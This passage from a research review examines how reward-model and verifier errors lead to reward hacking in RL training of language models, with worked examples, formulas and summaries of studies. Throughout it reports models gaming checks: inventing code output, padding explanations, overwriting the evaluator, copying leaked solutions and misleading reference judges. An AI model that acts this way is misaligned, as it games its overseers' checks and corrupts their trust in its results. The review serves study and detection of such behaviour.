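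This tolerance has limits. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and report a case in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after researchers flipped 30 percent of the rewards. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower final accuracy if training penalises drift from the starting model. *Rate or Fate?* shows that the policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point closer to the starting model.

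None of this is reward hacking as long as J stays positive. Correct answers are then most likely to be accepted, so a policy can't increase its reward by writing wrong answers on purpose.

### One exploitable kind of wrong answer

The theory assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, but reward models tend to overrate particular kinds of answer, such as those written in an elaborate style. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter.

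A policy writes three kinds of answer to a problem. Correct answers make up 10 percent and score 0.80. Ordinary wrong answers make up 89 percent and score 0.05. The remaining 1 percent are wrong answers of a kind that the reward model overrates, and they score 0.95. The policy then trains with a penalty of strength β on drift from the starting model. With t for 1/β, the best trade-off described earlier changes the share of each kind to

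$$\text{share}_i(t) = \frac{\text{share}_i(0)\, e^{t \cdot \text{score}_i}}{\sum_j \text{share}_j(0)\, e^{t \cdot \text{score}_j}}$$

A larger t means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimisation. A harder problem has the same three scores, but its starting shares are 1 percent correct, 98 percent ordinary wrong and 1 percent overrated.

| t | Easier: correct | Easier: overrated | Easier: average score | Harder: correct | Harder: overrated | Harder: average score |
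|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.13 | 1% | 1% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 48% | 7% | 0.48 | 8% | 12% | 0.22 |
| 7 | 75% | 21% | 0.81 | 23% | 65% | 0.81 |
| 15 | 51% | 49% | 0.87 | 10% | 90% | 0.94 |
| 30 | 10% | 90% | 0.94 | 1% | 99% | 0.95 |

On the easier problem, the share of correct answers peaks at 75 percent near t = 7 and falls back to 10 percent by t = 30. On the harder problem, it never exceeds 23 percent. The average score keeps rising in both cases, so someone who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

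Early on, both correct and overrated answers grow at the expense of ordinary wrong ones, which score far lower. Once few ordinary wrong answers remain, the small gap between 0.95 and 0.80 decides the outcome. The odds of a correct answer against an overrated one are

$$\frac{\text{share}_{\text{correct}}(t)}{\text{share}_{\text{overrated}}(t)} = \frac{\text{share}_{\text{correct}}(0)}{\text{share}_{\text{overrated}}(0)} \times e^{-0.15t}$$

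These odds start at 10 to 1 on the easier problem, so correct answers stay ahead until about t = 15. On the harder problem they start at 1 to 1, and overrated answers lead as soon as training begins.

The ranking accuracy at the start is 99 percent on both problems, because the reward model scores a correct answer above about 99 in every 100 wrong ones. Hacking is much worse on the harder problem even though accuracy is no lower. The difference comes only from the solve rate, which determines how many correct answers there are relative to overrated wrong ones.

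This conclusion assumes that overrated answers are equally common on both problems. That is plausible when answers are overrated for flattery or confident formatting, which take no skill at the problem. If overrated answers were also ten times rarer on the harder problem, correct answers would reach 67 percent on it, close to the 75 percent on the easier problem.

Training also changes the reward model's ranking accuracy on the policy's own answers. By t = 7 on the easier problem, 86 percent of the policy's wrong answers are overrated, and accuracy has fallen from 99 to 14 percent, although the reward model's scores have not changed. Low accuracy measured late in training may therefore be a result of hacking rather than its cause.

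### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for reward to rise while correctness falls. They consider a fixed verifier that accepts or rejects answers and never rejects a correct one. They call an accepted wrong answer a hack. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). Training in tiny steps without sampling noise never lowers p, and at some point it raises p while lowering correctness if and only if, at some moment,

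$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is how fast the share of correct answers falls as hacks make up more of the accepted answers, and the right side is how fast it rises as the verifier accepts more answers. For example, if the verifier accepts 60 percent of answers and 20 percent of those are hacks, 48 percent of all answers are correct. If acceptance then rises to 62 percent and the hacked share to 24 percent, the loss is about 2.4 percentage points and the gain about 1.6, so the share of correct answers falls to about 47 percent even though the reward has gone up.

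A second condition states when the hacked share grows. For correct answers G, hacks H and rejected answers N, let s be the average direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make that kind of answer more likely. The hacked share grows if and only if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. The other term, hack bias, is never negative and increases with q. A larger hacked share therefore tends to make further growth more likely, because hacks then supply more of the rewarded examples.

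The inequality is easiest to interpret for a policy that chooses among one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, with a separate adjustable number for each. The left side then simplifies to 2q − 1, so the hacked share grows exactly when hacks outnumber correct answers. With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the easier problem in the invented example would start at 9 percent, well below this 50 percent threshold, and the harder one would start exactly at it. *Rate or Fate?* finds the same effect among different kinds of correct answer: GRPO ends up favoring the kind that was most common at the start.

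In a real language model, all answers share the same parameters, so leakage can act in either direction. Moya and colleagues ran small simulations in which hacked answers initially made up 10, 30 or 50 percent of accepted answers. Correctness rose throughout at 10 percent, rose and then fell at 30 percent, and fell throughout at 50 percent.

They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent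 were correct. Because the researchers had taught the model the hack and put the hint in every prompt, the experiment shows how far a known hack can spread but not how likely a model is to discover one.

### Which errors a policy learns to exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested which verifier errors lead to reward hacking by adding them one at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier. Their models had to add and subtract long decimal numbers. One error made the verifier accept any answer containing a particular word, even if the result was wrong. Random errors in the same setting mostly delayed learning.

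Accuracy depended heavily on which word earned a reward. Gupta and Joshi report that the model solved 85.6 percent of problems with the perfect verifier, 64.3 percent when "Certainly" earned a reward, and 0.6 percent when "python" did. With "Certainly", the model opened its answer with the word and then mostly calculated correctly. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

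Egashira and colleagues explain the difference through what they call conditional advantage. For a pattern such as a word or phrase, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} A^*(y)$$

Here S is the set of sampled answers that contain the pattern, and A* is the adjusted reward that each would earn from a perfect verifier. C is positive if answers with the pattern are more often correct than other answers to the same problem. Egashira and colleagues then trained models on verifiers that rewarded various three-token phrases, and the outcome depended on C and on how common the phrase was at the start:

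- Common phrases with a negative C made performance collapse, because training reinforced a habit that leads to wrong answers.
- Common phrases with a positive C mostly led to a plateau. The policy still did useful work, but it stopped improving once nearly every answer earned a reward.
- Rare phrases with a positive C could spread along with the correct answers that contained them and also cause a plateau.
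- Rare phrases with a negative C became rarer still and did no harm.

The last case shows that training can remove an error before the policy exploits it. But a rare error can also lead to reward hacking. In the invented example, the overrated answers start at 1 percent and still come to dominate. They score higher than correct answers, whereas the planted phrases earned the same reward as a correct answer.

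A lower error rate can also lead to a worse outcome. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer within a set distance of the right one, and performance reached a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range to cover only answers on one side, either too high or too low. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but final performance was worse, especially for one of the two models. One-sided errors push the policy away from the right answer, which stays in the middle of the accepted range when errors go in both directions.

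Rejecting correct answers was far less harmful. When the verifier rejected everything written in English, almost no answer earned a reward at first. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved much as usual.

These mistakes were planted in simple arithmetic, and natural mistakes may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs pass. J was well above zero, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any family. But an average over all tasks would have hidden a problem in one run, where close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance.

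There is some direct evidence that difficulty encourages exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it, and hacking succeeded most easily when reward for honest solutions was scarce. They also describe a logic benchmark in which models are told to find a rule but are graded only on how they label the examples. On up to 74 percent of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels without finding a rule. In both settings, the policy could take the shortcut regardless of how well it could solve the problem, as with the overrated answers in the invented example.

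Reward hacking also requires a policy that can produce the answers the verifier overrates. Gupta and Joshi note that some policies are too weak to do this, so a verifier can be safe with one policy and exploitable by a stronger one.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Reward models can also fail without misranking a single answer. A different Razin paper, by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proves that learning is slow if the scores hardly differ between the answers that a policy is likely to write. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the average squared distance of a score from the mean score for that prompt. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

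$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

If two equally likely answers have scores that differ by 1, the variance of the scores is 0.25. If the scores differ by only 0.01, the order and the ranking accuracy stay the same, but the variance is 10,000 times smaller and the lower bound on training time is about 22 times larger. Rescaling all the scores doesn't always solve this, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to answers the policy almost never writes and nearly equal scores to the common ones.

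Razin and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at improving true quality than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others, so the policy quickly learns to produce it. This is an extreme case, and the researchers do not claim that accuracy is harmful.

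Razin and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary RLHF. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the standard of true quality and trained five reward models on its judgements. These five correctly ranked between 59 and 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own answers, and their reward variances were between 0.31 and 0.63. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking exactly but compressed the differences between scores, so it had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against each reward model.

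Training with the perfectly accurate reward model improved true quality significantly more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with the average of the two. The negative correlation with accuracy partly reflects the choice of reward models, since one of only six was built to be accurate but slow to improve true quality.

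In the first couple of passes, training on an inaccurate reward model did better than training directly on ArmoRM's scores. But with longer training, true quality under these reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Reward variance therefore determines how fast the policy changes, and accuracy affects whether those changes improve true quality. Among four publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

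Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however small the differences between scores.

The effect of a reward model's errors also depends on problem difficulty, through reward variance. Even a perfect checker that gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones has a reward variance of only 0.01 at a solve rate of 1 percent, compared with 0.25 at 50 percent. Real improvement is therefore slow on very hard problems, while a kind of answer that the reward model overrates may be much more common than correct answers and give the policy a stronger signal.

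### Properties that matter besides average accuracy

Someone deciding whether to train a policy against a reward model needs to know several things that its average accuracy does not reveal:

- **The highest-scoring wrong answers.** An error is most dangerous if it puts a recognisable kind of wrong answer above correct ones. Random errors of the same overall frequency mostly slow training down.
- **How often the policy writes such answers.** The useful comparison is with how often it writes correct ones, and a low solve rate makes that comparison worse.
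- **What else comes with the rewarded habit.** A habit that accompanies good work tends to limit progress, while one that replaces the work can destroy the policy's ability to do the task.
- **The strength of optimisation.** In the invented example the same reward model is helpful at t = 7 and useless at t = 30.
- **The spread of scores.** Scores must differ enough among the answers that this particular policy writes.

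A fall in ranking accuracy on hard tasks is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reward hacking.

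## Checking for reward hacking during training

A reward model can pass every test before policy training begins and become unreliable a few hundred steps later, because training can make the answers that the reward model overrates more common. Detecting this requires testing the reward model throughout training against a reference judgement that has no influence on the policy.

### Comparing the reward with a reference

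The check has four steps:

1. Before training, set aside a fixed set of prompts and sort them into bins by the policy's solve rate.
2. At regular intervals, starting at step zero, sample answers from the current policy and score each one with both the reward model and the reference judgement.
3. Plot both average scores against training steps, separately for each bin.
4. When the curves separate, read the answers that the reward model scores highly and the reference judgement rejects.

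A gap between the curves suggests hacking only if it grows, because a lenient reward model scores answers too highly from the start. If the reward keeps rising while the reference score levels off, further training no longer improves the answers. If the reference score falls, training is making them worse, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as overoptimisation.

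The measurement at step zero shows which bad answers the policy wrote before training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares later measurements with this one to separate hacking that training creates from hacking that it fails to remove. In one experiment, a model answering questions about charts earned reward just for using the right format. Its reward increased 4.7-fold, but its accuracy increased only 1.1-fold.

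Plotting correctness separately for each difficulty bin can reveal a large loss on hard prompts that a small gain on easy ones could cancel out in the overall average. If a tenth of the prompts are hard, a 20-point fall in correctness on them lowers the average by only 2 points.

The check is more sensitive when the reward model and the reference score the same answers. Suppose the reward model accepts 60 percent of answers and the reference accepts 55 percent. With a separate sample of 1,000 answers for each, the 95 percent margin of error on the gap is about 4.3 percentage points. If both score the same 1,000 answers and disagree on 7 percent, the margin is about 1.6 points.

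The checks also have to continue for the whole run. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Two curves that agree at step 200 are therefore only mildly reassuring, because exploitation may start later.

Finally, the policy may also learn to exploit the reference. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, policies trained against judges that reason before scoring produced answers that also misled the stronger judge used as the reference. The training reward and the reference score then rise together, so the plot shows no sign of reward hacking. Answer keys and program tests are harder to exploit, but many open-ended tasks have neither. For those tasks, a panel of judges from different developers lowers the risk of shared errors, and experts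 can read a sample of the answers on which the judges agree.

### Early evidence that quality peaks

The idea that too much selection can backfire on a verifier appeared early in work on mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K word problems and a verifier for them. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a GPT-3 model, labelled each as correct or incorrect based on its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems, the verifier picked the solution it scored highest from many samples.

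With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the Gaussian model of best-of-N, random errors slow the improvement but don't reverse it, so the fall suggests that some wrong solutions score higher than most correct ones.

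Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall systematically. They replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on most of those labels. Policies were then trained against a small reward model, while the gold model's scores provided the reference curve.

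Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the distance between the policy and its starting point. Their measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(π/π_start) over the policy's answers. This is the same log ratio that the penalty in RLHF uses. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting score set to zero, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{for best-of-N}$$

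$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning}$$

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so it grows very slowly with N. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples, but it is already 0.99 with 16 samples and is still 1.16 with 60,000. By contrast, in reinforcement learning without a penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run that continues too long can go far past the peak.

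Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-N using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data both raised gold scores and reduced their decline. The penalty on drift made the gold score settle earlier but did not raise the score at a given distance, so its effect resembled stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

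"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" examines whether a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons predicts how well it holds up under optimization. The hypothesis was that two reward models with equal loss would do equally well under best-of-1,000, whatever their size and amount of training data. The results gave weak evidence for this.

The pattern also appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the reference.

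Gao and colleagues' gold model is a learned reward model that also makes errors, and they did not separate easy prompts from hard ones. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) comes closer to testing correctness. It asks a language model to combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, so a program can check every answer. When a policy was trained against a learned reward model without the usual restraints, its accuracy soon dropped to zero, and many of its wrong answers received high rewards.

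### A better verifier that was easier to exploit

Training a verifier to be more accurate can introduce new weaknesses. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with known answers. A rule-based checker compared each final answer with the answer key. It almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 14 percent of correct ones on average, typically because their format differed from the key's. A small language model therefore rechecked every answer the rules had rejected. This second verifier could only turn rejections into acceptances, so any new mistake it made would be to accept a wrong answer, which a policy could exploit.

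Huang and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after training it as a verifier. On answers that the rules had rejected, training raised its precision from 68 to 73 percent and its true-positive rate from 49 to 62 percent. Both rates look low because the rules had already handled the easy cases.

At each checkpoint, GPT-4o scored the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. With the untrained verifier, the reward stayed close to the GPT-4o score, and the policy averaged 57.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 percent using the rules alone. With the trained verifier, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations, but the GPT-4o score did not rise with it. The GPT-4o score later fell steeply, and the policy collapsed. Many of the rewarded answers contained no mathematics. The best checkpoint from that run averaged 55.6 percent.

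A follow-up test used 471 problems and several types of answer designed to deceive a verifier. For the main types, the trained verifier accepted 11 to 35 percent of the deceptive answers, and the untrained one accepted 5 to 26 percent. Although the untrained verifier did not do much better, no policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the answers that would have deceived it.

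They also tested xVerify-3B, a verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It accepted at most about 1 percent of the deceptive answers, and when a policy trained against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o score throughout. xVerify-3B was also more accurate than the verifier that failed, with a precision of 90 percent and a true-positive rate of 78 percent on the rejected answers. The results therefore show that a verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how it treats answers that no ordinary policy writes, not that accuracy makes a verifier easier to exploit.

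### Weak and strong judges

For tasks without an answer key, developers often have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. They compared each judge's grades with those of a panel of three frontier models from different developers. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

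Besides plotting the two curves, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated an exploitation rate every 25 iterations:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge accepts it at the current checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The rate therefore reflects what training is currently teaching and excludes earlier mistakes that persist.

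With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. The exploitation rate climbed from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong judge, the reward and the panel's score stayed close, and the exploitation rate showed no upward trend, remaining between 15 and 21 percent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 percent on science questions. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same increase on medical questions under the weak judge.

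The exploitation rate can be high without any hacking, because criteria that have just switched from unmet to met include many of a judge's random mistakes. It can also rise because the policy has few real improvements left to make. But an outside benchmark supports the main finding. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

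The difference between the judges was larger in training than in the static test. In the static test, the weak judge wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as the strong one and 3.6 times as many science criteria. Training with the weak judge led to about seven times as many exploited criteria as training with the strong one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

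Three frontier judges are expensive to consult at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample answers, and compare the probability that the policy gives each answer with and without the rubric in view. Averaged over answers, the signal is

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})}{\text{length of } y}\right]$$

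Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric. Within each run, Δ correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of the score's own peak. The training reward did not reveal when the score began to fall, since under the weak judge it kept rising until the end or almost the end of the run.

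Because the panel and the training judge use the same rubric, the gap between their scores cannot show anything the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the policy trained on medical questions using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it did not. The reference for a rubric-based reward should therefore include some judgements of overall quality.

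### Known errors and an exact reference

GPT-4o and panels of frontier models can be wrong too. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) designed a task with an exact reference. A 4-billion-parameter model has to explain why a set of access-control rules allows or blocks a request, citing features such as the user's role. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out which features decide each case. An explanation gets the highest true score if it cites exactly those features.

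Arunkumar and colleagues added several known flaws to this exact verifier and trained the model against each flawed version for 150 steps. Before training, they measured how often each version preferred the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. Ranking accuracy is 100 percent minus that figure. The true score was 0.73 at the start. Where a row of the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

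| What the verifier does | Ranking accuracy before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Scores exactly | 100% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Confuses some related features | 97% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 96% | 0.82 |
| Ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | 87% | 0.69 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 86% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 79% | 0.67, 0.64 |
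| Misreads 30% of features at random | 69% | 0.64 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block verdict | 50% | 0.71 |

Apart from the last row, the true score falls steadily as ranking accuracy falls, so here a static test predicted the damage well. In the last row, the rewards looked accurate, but nearly every explanation gave the right verdict and earned the same reward, so the algorithm had no differences to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

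Ranking accuracy did not predict whether a flawed verifier would lead to reward hacking. The verifier that ignores irrelevant features and the one that misreads 15 percent of features had almost the same ranking accuracy and led to similar true scores, but only the first could be exploited. A model trained against it learned to pad its explanations with extra features, and its reward ended far above its true score. With the second verifier, random misreading lowered the reward below the true score, and the model could not learn any habit that would raise it.

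Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, meaning the loss of true score compared with exact rewards, in a formula:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

where s is the share of misranked pairs and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards differ enough to teach anything. The fitted β was 1.81 for verifiers that score explanations too highly on average and 0.77 for those that score them too low. With s at 20 percent and u at 50 percent, the loss would be about 0.18 for the first kind and 0.08 for the second.

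The formula predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, the verifier that checks only whether the cited features settle the decision caused a loss in all ten runs, and a clear one in seven. However, the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounts for the difference. In one model, better preparation before reinforcement learning turned a negligible loss into a substantial one, which fits the suspicion that some policies are too weak to hack.

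A language model used as the judge did no measurable harm in this task. Its ranking accuracy was 91 percent, and on average it scored explanations slightly too low.

### Why inexpensive judges can still work

Verifier errors look much less serious in other experiments. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on rubric-graded tasks in medicine, law and finance. They screened 52 language models as judges, selected 12 for training runs, and scored the resulting policies with three frontier models. They used F1 to measure each judge's agreement with the same frontier models.

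A judge's agreement with the frontier models poorly predicted how good a policy it would produce. On HealthBench, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 when trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier models more than Grok 4.20 did. With Gemma 4 26B, an open model, the policy scored 0.45. Averaged over all the tasks, policies trained with Gemma scored within one point (on a scale of 100) of those trained with the best judge, and Gemma cost 98.8 percent less to run than the frontier models.

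Some of the paper's results are less encouraging than its title. Training with the judge that had the lowest reported agreement, an F1 of 0.54 on hard medical tasks, left the smallest policy well below its starting score. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 on the same tasks, but training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen produced a policy worse than the untrained model. Plesner and colleagues do not claim to know why the two outcomes differed.

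Several differences in design could reconcile these results with the evidence of hacking. One is the quality of the judges, since even a cheap judge can be good. Plesner and colleagues chose their judges from a large pool, and most of the ones they used in training were capable models. In the static test by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, agreed with the panel on about 90 percent of criteria, far more than GPT-4o-mini did.

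Plesner and colleagues measure success by the finished policy's score, while Mahmoud and colleagues measure it by the growing gap between two curves. A policy can exploit its judge on some criteria and improve on others. The policy that exploited GPT-4o-mini still kept three quarters of its peak gain on HealthBench, so its training would count as a partial success by Plesner and colleagues' measure.

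The size of the reward from a single exploit may also matter. In the mathematics experiments by Huang and colleagues, one deceptive answer earned the full reward on any problem. With a rubric, fooling the judge on one criterion earns only that criterion's share, and the policy has to meet the other criteria or find more exploits to earn the rest. No one seems to have tested this explanation directly.

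The measure of agreement is also noisy, because Plesner and colleagues calculated it from 20 hard tasks per subject, plus 20 easier ones for the mixed comparison. It weights all criteria equally, although the reward does not, and it cannot distinguish random mistakes from the systematically inflated scores that were harmful in the experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues.

For someone concerned with hard tasks, the most important limitation is that Plesner and colleagues trained their policies only on easier tasks and kept all the hard ones for evaluation. The results show that a policy can do better on hard tasks after an inexpensive judge has graded its work on easier ones, but not that the judge would be safe to train against on hard tasks.

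Together, the experiments suggest that accuracy before training is good for ruling out the worst verifiers but much less useful for choosing among decent ones. This fits the earlier finding that RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results better than training results. It also fits a comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, in which a judge using checklists was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies.

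### Hack rates on harder tasks

Another group of experiments changes the difficulty of the task instead of the verifier. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games, such as a leaked solution that a model could find and copy, and automatically recorded when a model used one. Five language models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle at five levels of difficulty, ten times at each level. Harder levels had fewer guesses, more disks or more initial shuffles. For most models and games, the share of runs in which the model used a shortcut (the hack rate) rose steadily with difficulty.

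With ten runs per level, a hack rate of 30 percent has a margin of error of about 28 points, so the evidence comes from the repeated pattern rather than any one comparison. Part of the rise could also be due to game length, since a game with more disks takes more moves and gives the model more chances to find the shortcut. That explanation works less well for Wordle, where harder games allow fewer guesses.

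Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic programming and command-line tasks. They placed the solutions and tests in a folder with a notice that the model should not explore it. In runs where the instructions also told the model to avoid any unintended way of solving the task, hacking was more common on harder tasks, averaged over five models. Overall rates ranged from 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All these rates are lower bounds, because the method detects only the planted shortcuts.

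This benchmark measures a task's difficulty by the average time models took to solve it. This is somewhat awkward because hacking can affect that time, since models may spend time looking for a shortcut or save time by copying a solution. Longer runs also give models more opportunity to hack, although half of the first hacks came within the first quarter of a run.

Unlike these two studies, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained a model, using programming problems with a flaw in the automatic grading. It used three training sets of equal size, on which the model initially solved 20, 38 and 49 percent of problems. Without countermeasures, the model learned to hack in every run on the hardest set and in 60 percent of runs on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later.

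With ten runs on each set, the difference between 100 and 60 percent could be due to chance, but the statistical evidence for the delay is much stronger. Wong and colleagues suggest that easier problems provide more rewards for correct solutions, which puts less pressure on the model to change its approach. This agrees with the mathematics of exploitable errors, in which a higher solve rate gives correct answers an initial advantage.

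Hacking does not always increase with difficulty. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that every model it tested hacked less on LeetCode than on HumanEval, a set of easier programming problems. It attributes this to hacks also being harder to carry out on harder problems. *EvilGenie* (2025), a programming benchmark for reward hacking, found less hacking among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models than among its less capable ones, but could not rule out that the hacking had shifted to tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

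The type of shortcut probably explains much of the disagreement. Copying a leaked solution is equally easy on easy and hard tasks, so it becomes more attractive relative to honest solving as tasks get harder. If the hack itself takes programming skill, a harder task can be too difficult for the model to either solve or hack.

All of these experiments on difficulty use programmed rewards or planted loopholes, so none of them shows a learned reward model losing accuracy on harder tasks. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that reward hacking can start sooner on harder tasks even if accuracy doesn't fall. The grading had the same flaw for all three training sets, but the model learned to exploit it soonest on the hardest one.

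### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to measure task difficulty, a learned reward model's accuracy and reward hacking together. Existing studies each cover some of these. Mahmoud and colleagues measured judges' accuracy and hacking but did not sort the questions by difficulty. Wong and colleagues varied difficulty and measured hacking, but the reward came from a program instead of a learned reward model. Plesner and colleagues separated hard tasks from easier ones and measured agreement, but they did not track hacking during training or train a policy on the hard tasks.

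A puzzle like the one in *(N,K)-Puzzle* would suit the missing experiment, because a program can check every answer and more numbers make the puzzle harder. Researchers could train several reward models on different amounts of data and measure how accurately each one ranks answers to the same puzzle, at each level of difficulty. They would then train copies of one policy in four conditions: easy or hard puzzles, each with a more accurate or a less accurate reward model. The two levels of accuracy would have to be the same for easy and hard puzzles.

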